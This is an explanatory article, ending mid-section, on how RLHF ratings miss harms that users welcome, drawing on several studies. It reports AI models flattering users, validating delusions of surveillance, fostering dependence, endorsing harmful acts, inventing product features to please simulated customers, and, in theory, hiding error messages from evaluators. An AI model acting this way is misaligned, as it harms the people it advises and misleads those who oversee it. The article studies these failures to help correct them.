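# Harms that raters of AI systems miss because the people affected welcome them

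## Which harms do people welcome, and who rates AI replies?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. This training alone does not make a model a good assistant, so companies train it further, partly on people's judgments of its replies. These judgments are a good guide for many tasks, since most people can tell whether an answer followed their instructions or whether code runs. They are less reliable for welcomed harms, which are effects that leave a person worse off by a stated standard, though the person likes the reply that causes them when receiving it. Four kinds recur in the research on AI assistants: flattery, agreement with delusions, encouragement of emotional dependence, and persuasion that goes unnoticed.

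A man might tell an assistant that his sister insulted him at dinner, and ask whether he should cut her off. Reply A is that he is right and deserves better. Reply B is that the evening sounds painful, followed by a question about how his sister might tell the story. Both replies are kind, and neither contains a statement that anyone could look up and find false, but A endorses his reading of events while B only sympathizes with his feelings. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training assistants for long-term well-being, treats this distinction as central and defines sycophancy as agreement or endorsement without justification. The man will probably like A more, but whether it is better for him depends partly on things he hasn't written down, such as what his sister said and how the two have treated each other for the last twenty years.

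### Who rates a reply, and what each rater sees

The man is the recipient, and he can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the reply. In one sense nobody has better information, because he knows his sister and what he left out of his message. But he normally sees only the reply he got, so if that was A, he rates it without learning that B was possible. He also gives an in-the-moment rating, during or just after the exchange, before he has phoned his sister or decided not to. A hindsight rating would come later, once he had seen what followed.

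Companies and researchers also pay crowdworkers to rate replies addressed to somebody else, often one reply at a time with little of the surrounding conversation (a turn-level rating). Whether these outside raters are more detached than the man depends on their instructions. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), a study of what people like in a conversation partner, had outside annotators assess each dialogue as if they were the user. A conscientious crowdworker following that instruction will try to predict what would please the man, and will pick A for the same reason he does.

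Outside readers also have trouble judging the qualities of a reply separately. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied people who read transcripts of chats between users and a recommender system. For many of the qualities on the questionnaire, the readers' ratings reflected one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. If the same happens with personal advice, a reader who finds reply A warm is likely to rate it as helpful and trustworthy too.

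Clinicians know what tends to happen to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of replies or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They were reviewing text, however, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians ordinarily draw on body language, posture and a long history with the patient, very little of which is available in a transcript.

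An AI judge is a language model instructed to score or label another model's replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled chatbots' handling of suicide risk as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Anthropic has Claude rank possible responses against a written account of the values the company wants it to have, and can train later versions of Claude on the rankings. AI judges can review far more conversations than people can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to sort 1.5 million conversations from about a week of December 2025, far more than a panel of psychiatrists could read. But the judge has no more information about the sister than a crowdworker does, and its verdict depends heavily on who wrote its instructions and for what purpose. *Using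 LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) assessed replies to users with symptoms of psychosis by criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. A judge told only to pick the more helpful reply would have no such criteria to apply.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Suppose a rater compares the two dinner replies and picks A. The company stores the man's message, both replies and the choice. This record is a preference label, and so is a thumbs-up or a score out of five. Once the company has enough labels, its engineers use them to train a preference model. This model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a number, which is higher when raters would be more likely to choose that reply.

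The number then serves as a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes replies to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to read the new replies at this stage, because the preference model stands in for the raters. Some methods skip the preference model and adjust the assistant directly on the labels. Either way, a rater's choice about a quarrel at dinner affects how the assistant answers other people about other quarrels. Even a modest majority for A across many similar pairs shifts the training towards replies like A.

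Companies also train assistants on signals other than people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its reward signals consider, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules of behaviour, and liked by users. For one update in April 2025, OpenAI added a separate signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Before a release, the company also gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how much they use the model. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial data generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

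A harm label, unlike a preference label, records that a rater judged a reply harmful, usually against a list of categories. Developers use harm labels to train safety classifiers, which are programs that separate safe from unsafe content. Jafari and colleagues give Llama Guard as an example. The choice of categories matters more here than the raters' diligence. Reply A contains no threat, slur or recipe for a weapon, so a rater using an ordinary list of categories would not label it harmful. The harm labels for A and B would then be the same, and only the preference label would distinguish the two replies.

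The lists of harms to test for can grow. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the safety evaluations able to block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. That October, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. This is a real change, but it covers the more clinical cases, which do not include the man with the quarrelsome sister.

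### Four harms that feel good

Flattery is praise or agreement beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. For example, an assistant tells a woman that her business plan is exceptional, although it has no customers in it, and she quits her job. Flattery need not involve compliments. Reply A flatters the man's judgment if he behaved badly at dinner and the reply tells him he was right. Many of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found gushing opening lines irritating and thought they made the system less credible, so users can catch at least the crude sort of flattery themselves. Only about 0.26% of users voiced the worry that constant praise inflates people's sense of their own importance. This low figure is weak evidence, because people whose self-importance has grown are not well placed to report it.

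Validation of delusions means confirming a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. For example, a user suspects that strangers' car number plates carry messages for him, and the assistant agrees that the pattern is too precise to be chance. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof of organised surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED", while the user's story grew more elaborate. Users may value such replies highly. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) describes a user named Brooks who regarded ChatGPT as an "engaging intellectual partner". Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, reviewed the transcript and concluded that over 80% of the chatbot's messages should have been flagged for faults such as overvalidation and unwavering agreement, though this is one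 reviewer's assessment of one case.

A user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if no single reply is at fault. For example, a lonely student might talk to a chatbot every evening, find it more patient than her friends, and after some months stop returning their calls. OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Sharma and colleagues grade reliance from habitual checking, through distress when the assistant is unavailable, to being unable to get through a day without it. Users sometimes recognise the attraction while they feel it. One interviewee in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who use generative AI for emotional support, called the AI's instant, judgement-free feedback "sort of addicting". Twelve participants worried about the tendency of these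 systems to please.

Unnoticed persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs or values that the person does not trace to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She starts out thinking that the forest matters. During a pleasant and apparently balanced conversation, pressure she does not notice leads her to conclude that economic needs should come first. This case differs from the other three because she enjoys the clear explanation rather than the persuasion that comes with it, whereas the flattered man enjoys the flattery itself. She rates the conversation after her opinion has changed, so it looks sensible to her.

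Raters have much less trouble with other kinds of harm. An insult offends the recipient immediately. Instructions for making a poison may delight the person who asked for them, but the danger is obvious from the text, most of it falls on other people, and every list of harm categories includes it. Ordinary errors need a little more care, because a traveller who is given the wrong train time also likes the reply at first. But he likes it despite the error, and because he wants to catch the train, he will rate it lower once he gets to the platform. Someone with a timetable could have found the error earlier. The man who has quarrelled with his sister likes reply A because of the very thing that may harm him, and he has no comparable reference to check it against. The two categories can overlap, since an invented fact that supports a delusion is both an error and a welcomed harm.

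### By what standard is a welcomed effect a harm?

Reply A is harmful if it leaves the man worse off, even if he looked perfectly happy with it. His happiness does matter under hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains as the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. But few hedonists would count only the minute in which he reads the reply. If they did, they would find no harm, and the thumbs-up would accurately measure his good. Jeremy Bentham counted the duration of pleasures and pains as well as their intensity, so the years without his sister count too.

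Many people also doubt that pleasure is all that matters. The usual thought experiment is a machine that would give a person a simulated life, as enjoyable as they like. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) reports that most people recoil from it, mainly because they want to do things and not merely experience doing them. Similarly, the man presumably wants to be right about his sister, and feeling right is a poor substitute even though the two feel the same to him.

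A reply can feel good without being harmful. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which is largely about the dangers of sycophancy, accepts that flattering feedback can provide emotional support in the short term. Agreement is also correct when the user is right. People rely on doctors, accountants and satellite navigation, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly do not count deference or the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. A test for welcomed harm therefore has to separate comfort that does people good from comfort that harms them later. At least four tests are available, but none is quite satisfactory.

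One way to identify these harms is by later regret, which has the advantage that the people affected make the judgment themselves. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages the assistant drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But regret requires that people discover what went wrong, and many never do. A man who cuts off his sister and never hears from her again may always believe he was right. Even people who regret a decision have no particular reason to return to the chat and report it, which is why Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

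A second test is what the person would choose if well informed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, applies this test to reliance. The acceptable forms are those that a person "would endorse on reflection". Somebody who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn programming, and it is fine to just provide the code. The test works well for cases where the person never feels regret, because it does not depend on the person discovering the harm. But nobody can observe what the person would choose if well informed. A transcript seldom shows a person's deeper values, and a rater who has to guess them is apt to substitute his own. People's actual choices do not settle the question either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of participants who had the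 option picked a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. They might or might not choose the same if they fully knew the effects on their friendships.

Measured outcomes seem more reliable, but they are hard to collect. They include whether the person's beliefs became more accurate, whether the relationship survived and whether health improved, and psychologists have established questionnaires for life satisfaction and related qualities. Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to train at least one mode of their assistants on such outcomes, concede that follow-up is hard and must protect privacy by design. They are responding to the objection that replies to follow-up surveys are sparse and biased, and that collecting them at scale could turn into surveillance. Researchers therefore tend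 to measure something easier to observe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is about intentions, as its title indicates, and an intention formed in an experiment may not lead to an outcome such as a family breaking up. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for stand-ins such as engagement, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a fair criticism of the present measures, but it doesn't establish how good the new ones would be.

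The last test is clinical judgment. Clinicians can apply it now, to a reply on a screen, but they may not agree. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors, using a shared rubric. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and a value near 0 means that one rater's scores barely predict another's. The results ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. Disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where agreement matters most. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists differed in their priorities rather than being careless. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture.

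Other studies are more encouraging. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77% of cases, though this is weaker than it sounds, since two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree half the time. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports agreement among clinicians of about 0.77 on its reliability scale, which is good by most conventions. The gap is most likely explained by the task. Clinicians can converge when they have a narrow question and a few defined grades, but they fall back on their own philosophies of care when asked broad questions about quality. Whether reply A is good for a man with a difficult sister is a broad question, and not obviously a clinical one.

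The four tests can also give different results for the same reply. Suppose that the sister has belittled her brother since childhood and that the dinner was just the latest occasion. He cuts contact with her, sleeps better, and never regrets it. By measured outcomes, reply A did him good. A clinician who read only his message might still reasonably fault the reply for encouraging a drastic step after hearing one side, because the assistant could not have known about the earlier belittling. Whether a company may overrule a satisfied adult on such grounds is a separate question. A rater who sees the man's message and reply A must judge without most of the relevant facts, and the training label does not record which facts were missing.

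## Why do ratings given in the moment miss harms that feel good?

When raters lack facts about a welcomed harm, most of those who err do so in the same direction, so their mistakes don't cancel out, even over thousands of labels. Missing facts would do little damage if some raters thought too well of a reply and others too badly, because the average would then be about right. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

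### A toy model of the two dinner replies

Suppose a reply has an immediate value m, which is how good it feels to read, and a later effect L on the person's life. Its true value is m + L, but the rater reports m + wL, where w is the share of the later effect that he foresees when he rates, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If w = 0, his rating reflects only how the reply feels.

Suppose reply A tells the man that he is right about his sister, and has m = 8 and L = −5. Reply B offers sympathy and a question, and has m = 6 and L = +1. B is the better reply because its total value is 7, against 3 for A. Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the model also needs a rule that turns a difference in reported value into a probability of choosing each reply. The usual rule is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, rule. If the rater reports a for A and b for B, he picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).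 Equal reports give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

| w | Reported value of A | Reported value of B | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 96% |
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 80% |
| 1/3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2% |

The rater's preference flips at w = 1/3, which is A's advantage in immediate value (2) divided by its disadvantage in later effect (6). The same division gives the threshold for any such pair. A rater can therefore notice some of the harm and still get the label wrong. For example, a rater who perceives a quarter of the harm (w = 1/4) picks A 62% of the time.

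Hiring more raters makes things worse. At w = 0.1, a single rater picks A 80% of the time, a majority of five picks it 94% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it more than 99.9% of the time. A company would normally take such agreement as a sign that the label is sound. More raters do help when the problem is carelessness. If raters perceive the whole of L but a difference in value affects their choice only a tenth as much, one rater wrongly picks A 40% of the time, but a majority of 101 picks B about 98% of the time. More labels average out the noise from carelessness, but they only measure the bias from a low w more precisely. A preference model trained on the w = 0.1 labels, 80% of which favor A, learns that A is worth 1.4 points more than B, when A is really worth 4 points less.

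Raters rarely miss insults. Suppose a third reply sneers at the man for whining, with m = −7 and L = −3. Almost every rater, including those with w = 0, prefers B to it. They need no foresight because the reply's immediate value and later effect are both negative. A company can therefore find that its labels work very well against rudeness and wrongly conclude that they work against harm in general.

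The usual way of collecting ratings has six features that matter here. Some lower w, and others would spoil the label even if w were 1.

### The rating comes before the consequences

The man presses the thumbs-up before he has phoned his sister, so he has to predict L, and his prediction is based partly on the reply he is rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by distinguishing a conversation's foresight value from its hindsight value. The foresight value is the benefit the person expects, given what he believes just after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected benefit under a model of the world that does not depend on what the assistant told him. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic, and developers who train it on in-the-moment ratings reward it for doing so.

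Liang and colleagues tested this by training two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer chose among three products and had to ask the assistant about their features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. As Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, its customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the score for their purchases fell below zero. One model told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

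The customers and judges in these training runs were language models, so the results show that the mechanism can operate but are little evidence of how often people would fall for it. The harm was also an ordinary error, which the customer discovers on unpacking the television, so the researchers' remedy of showing raters simulated consequences is well suited to a shop.

People also do things that they foresee will harm them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude the guest wants a refill, when the guest is hoping somebody will move the bowl. The paper is about social media, and the researchers assume a platform that wants its users to be happy but observes only how long they stay.

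They divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and take the reflective self's judgment as the user's real interest. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and costs it W, the value of doing something else instead. After each item its interest survives with probability q. The impulsive self goes on to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants, and Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. They derive two formulas:

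- expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected number of items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a user views two items and gains 4 when the content has no moreishness (p = 0). At p = 0.5 she views three and gains 3. At p = 0.8 she views six and gains nothing, and beyond that point her reflective self stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. Engagement rises with moreishness until she quits, and the platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether the content has become better or just harder to put down.

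The proof assumes that items come independently from a fixed distribution and that the user can estimate in advance what a visit will be worth. Kleinberg and colleagues also show, for a wider range of content, that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it either is more moreish than the best content or holds her interest longer while giving her less per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

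Ratings differ from usage measures such as session length, but companies look at both, and people can press a thumbs-up as impulsively as they open another post. The lonely student may approve of tonight's conversation even though she knows it will leave her with less sleep. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms compare engagement with surveys of how satisfied people were with their time. This is sensible if people answer the survey as their reflective selves, but it helps less if the conversation has changed what their reflective selves believe.

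### The reply changes the beliefs by which people judge it

Suppose reply A convinces the man that his sister was always bad for him. He now regards losing her as a small gain, so a later effect of −5 looks to him like +1. This makes w −0.2, and A wins 96% of comparisons. (For simplicity, this applies the same w to B, although B convinced him of nothing. If he judges B with w = 0.1, A still wins 95%.) Asking him to rate the replies later may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories and other false stories that Claude had validated. The users appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most kept believing them and expressed no regret.

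The standard theory of training assumes a single fixed reward function, a rule that gives a number to whatever the assistant does, so it can't represent an assistant that changes the person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces this single function with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the person might be in. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. The paper calls this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, after the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent acting step by step.

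Their main example is a man called Bob, to whom a system can show conspiracy theories. At first, Bob values this at −100, but once the system has converted him, he values each further exposure at +100. If the system shows him the theories at every step, the sum of his evaluations, each made in the state he is in at the time, is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. A system that maximises this sum will therefore convert him whenever its horizon is longer than two steps.

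Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a finite, deterministic setting with two reward functions, where one particular action irreversibly changes the person's reward function from the original to the new one. If the long-run average reward available after this change exceeds the best average available without it, then over a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of the person's current evaluations will cause the change. The theorem concerns what the objective rewards and does not establish whether a real training run would discover the strategy.

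RLHF may be more vulnerable than this, because raters usually judge an exchange after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare it to an objective they call final reward, under which the person judges everything from the state he ends up in. The total then leaves out the original Bob's −100, so converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. They suggest that flattery and hiding information by language models can be understood this way. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF as an example of a purely short-sighted objective. The comparison also works differently for outside raters. A crowdworker reading the dinner exchange isn't the one whose sister is involved, so the reply only needs to persuade him that the advice is good.

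Judging a system's influence by the person's earlier preferences can fail too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts talking to a therapy chatbot. A system faithful to his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's story can be retold, with every number unchanged, so that the influence looks desirable. We therefore cannot use the mathematics to determine whether the earlier or later self is right. People may approve afterwards of what changed them whether they learned something or a chatbot misled them.

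The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most careful one allows the system to act only if no reachable version of the person would rather it had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing. The toy model avoids this difficulty because L is set to −5 by assumption. Anyone who wants to correct a real rating has to defend a value for L using one of the imperfect standards for harm.

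### The rated unit is too small

Some harms come from a series of replies rather than from any single one. Suppose a lonely student has friendly chats with an AI late at night instead of phoning a friend. Each chat is worth one point more to her than a call would be, and no single chat does any damage, but after a hundred of them she has lost friendships worth 300 points. A rater with perfect foresight who judges the chats one at a time will correctly prefer each chat to a call. His labels add up to a gain of 100 points when she is actually 200 points worse off. They miss the lost friendships because nobody rated the chats as a series.

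Delusions also tend to develop gradually. In the surveillance stories that Sharma and colleagues found, Claude's validation continued for roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality escalated. A rater who sees only the fourth exchange may find a supportive answer to a worried person. Most conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts stayed at a stable level, however, so seeing only one exchange is less of an excuse for missing the fault in reply A, which is present in the first answer.

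Rating and training on longer stretches of interaction is a gamble, as Carroll and colleagues explain, because no horizon is safe against every kind of influence. A system trained over a short horizon cannot learn a manipulative strategy that takes more steps than the horizon contains, and it has less time to make up for the reward it loses at first by influencing somebody. Lengthening the horizon removes both protections. But short horizons hide delayed harms. In their example, a system that looks one step ahead always serves clickbait, which raises a user's immediate reward but makes him lose faith in the recommendations, while a system that looks further ahead avoids it.

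### The rater never sees the better reply

When the man gives reply A a thumbs-up, he compares it with what he expected, because he can't see reply B. Suppose he approves of any reply he values above 5. At w = 0.1, he values A at 7.5 and would have valued B at 6.1, so both would get a thumbs-up, and the labels would not show that B is actually four points better. Crowdworkers who compare pairs of replies are better placed, but only if one of the replies is good. If the model under training flatters the man in both, they can only choose the one that is better written.

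The missing reply is one case of a wider problem, in which evaluators see only part of what happens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. In its model, an assistant produces a sequence of events, and the evaluator observes part of it and forms a belief about the rest. He compares two sequences by the same logistic rule as in the toy model, using the value he expects each to have given that belief. The training algorithm then treats his choices as if he had seen everything.

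If an evaluator saw everything that happened, an unlimited number of comparisons would reveal the value of every sequence of events up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work and show what changes when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. If comparisons are again unlimited and the same events always produce the same observations, training favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator on average.

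Lang and colleagues' central theorem compares the trained behaviour with the truly best one. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the trained behaviour must have at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the evaluator overestimates the assistant by more on average than he would with the truly best behaviour, and the trained behaviour looks better to him. The second is overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to make the evaluator underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

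One example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. If the evaluator seldom suspects suppression, he prefers a clean log to one that shows a failure, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures. In a small simulation, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing the software openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

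In the dinner case, the hidden events are the sister's side of the story and whatever happens after the chat. A man whose sister insulted him out of nowhere and a man who provoked her for an hour may type the same message. Lang and colleagues show that developers sometimes cannot use labels to separate such cases, even if they know exactly what the evaluator sees and how he forms his beliefs. When two outcomes look the same to him, developers can infer from his choices only the outcomes' average value, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, no matter how many choices they collect.

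The theorem assumes an idealised evaluator, with fixed values and a consistent way of choosing. Lang and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. As an exception, an evaluator who knew precisely how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about the world would judge its policy without error, because he could work out the average result without observing anything. No such evaluator exists, though an expert who knows that an assistant tends to agree with everybody comes a little closer than a new user. Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the world, which leaves out the possibility that the assistant itself tells him what happened. This limitation is more serious here, because in a conversation about a quarrel, the assistant's account makes up much of what the rater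 reads. The theorem therefore supports the argument only by analogy.

### The instructions name no such harm

Even a perceptive rater has to answer the question on the form. Companies typically ask raters whether a reply is helpful and harmless, and Liang and colleagues point out that both depend on what the person goes on to do, not just on the text. A form that covers accuracy, politeness and following the user's request does not cover what the person does next. Reply A does well on such a form because it answers the man's question, while B arguably dodges it.

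A crowdworker may suspect that A will make the quarrel worse, but if she follows her instructions, she leaves that suspicion out of her rating. For training, the relevant w is the share of the later effect that ends up in the label, which can be far smaller than the share she noticed. The remaining causes deprive raters of information, but this one discards information a company has already paid for, so it is probably the cheapest to fix.

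Sharma and colleagues had to write their own scales before they could count the conversations that interested them. On their scale for distorted value judgments, a case is moderate if the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right and wrong. A rater using this scale could record her doubts if the man kept asking the AI to judge his family.

### Averages hide rare, severe cases

Companies often judge a new version of an assistant by its overall approval. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If an update doubled that rate, and every additional user affected switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up rate would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points.

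If the rate starts at 90%, a company would need about 2.4 million rated conversations on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with a small share of users, like the one OpenAI ran before its April 2025 GPT-4o update, is unlikely to collect that many. This calculation also assumes that the affected users object. If they welcome the harm, they may well approve, and the update would then look very slightly better.

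These severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. That figure counts conversations that could distort beliefs, not people whom a chatbot has deluded. The preference model is trained on few such cases, because a random sample of 100,000 conversations for labelling would contain about 76, among many requests for code and recipes.

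Breaking down the average by topic helps somewhat. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the distortions studied, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. A company that tracked relationship advice separately would have a much better chance of noticing a change. But it would need a measure other than approval, or it could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

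### When the argument fails

None of the three theory papers estimates w for conversations with an assistant. They show what training would reward under stated assumptions. In-the-moment ratings are good enough in many situations, the simplest being when later effects are small. If A's later effect were −0.5 instead of −5, A would be better than B, and the raters who chose it would be right.

Kleinberg and colleagues formalise this. If no available content has a moreishness above α, and the average value per item always lies within β of v₀, then the content that maximises engagement falls short of the best possible benefit by at most 2βn + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α), where n is the expected number of items viewed under the best content. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and n = 2, the shortfall is at most about 0.56, out of a possible benefit of around 4. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this situation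 to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely refill whenever it is empty. A person who asks an assistant to convert a recipe to metric units is probably in the same situation.

Ratings also work better when regret comes quickly. Many of the users who told Claude they had sent a message it drafted immediately regretted sending it. If they had rated the draft after sending it, w would have been close to 1. But the company would have to ask for the rating then, because a thumbs-up given when the draft first appeared would still count in the draft's favour.

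Users sometimes dislike a harmful behaviour in the moment, as the ChatGPT users who found gushing opening lines irritating did. A line that irritates them gets a low rating, as an insult would, even if its harm comes later, so training on approval should reduce it. The same training doesn't tend to reduce a calm, well-argued endorsement of a man's worst suspicions about his sister, which he is likely to welcome. This may be why complaints about a flattering tone are a poor guide to how much an assistant agrees with people.

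Finally, a harm may damage the signal that a company measures. Clickbait eventually drives users away, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, customers ruined by an assistant's bad business advice could cancel their subscriptions. But the lonely student comes back every evening, so the longer a company tracks her usage, the more satisfied she appears.

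## Do people rate flattery above advice that challenges them?

The toy model predicts that most raters will prefer the reply that tells the man he was right about his sister, but its numbers are invented. Researchers have shown similar replies to several thousand people. The fullest results are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The results broadly support the prediction, although the experiments compared flattery with replies much harsher than reply B.

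### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. For the first two sets, GPT-4o sorted the models' replies, and the researchers counted only those that explicitly endorsed or declined to endorse the action.

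Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline. Those differences average 48, so the models' average would be about 87%, more than twice the human rate. These rates leave out replies that took no explicit stance, which made up about 70% of a typical model's replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted those replies in various ways.

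On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the community. The community's figure was 0% by design, because the researchers chose only posts where the community had condemned the author. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the author about half the time. Without results from posts where the community sided with the author, we can't tell whether the models favour the person telling the story or are just bad at judging disputes.

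A different test helps to separate these explanations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. The model cleared the narrator in both versions of about 25% of the quarrels. This share fell to 19% when they told the model to judge claims on their merits, and rose to 63% when they told it to put agreement first. Sometimes neither party is in the wrong, so not all of the 25% is favouritism. GPT-5.4-mini seems to favour the narrator somewhat by default, but much less than when told to put agreement first.

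Endorsing the harmful statements is harder to excuse as a difference of opinion about manners. In one of them, a person was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. The models endorsed the action described in 47% of the replies that took a stance on such statements.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 that companies have since replaced. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected replies to 20 real conflicts from ten newer models and had the same models rate all the replies for sycophancy. The average scores were low to moderate on a seven-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, each above 4.3. Personal conflicts drew more sycophantic replies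 than conflicts at work. The newer models are still sycophantic, but the two studies use different measures, so they can't show whether the problem has shrunk.

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such replies affect people. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

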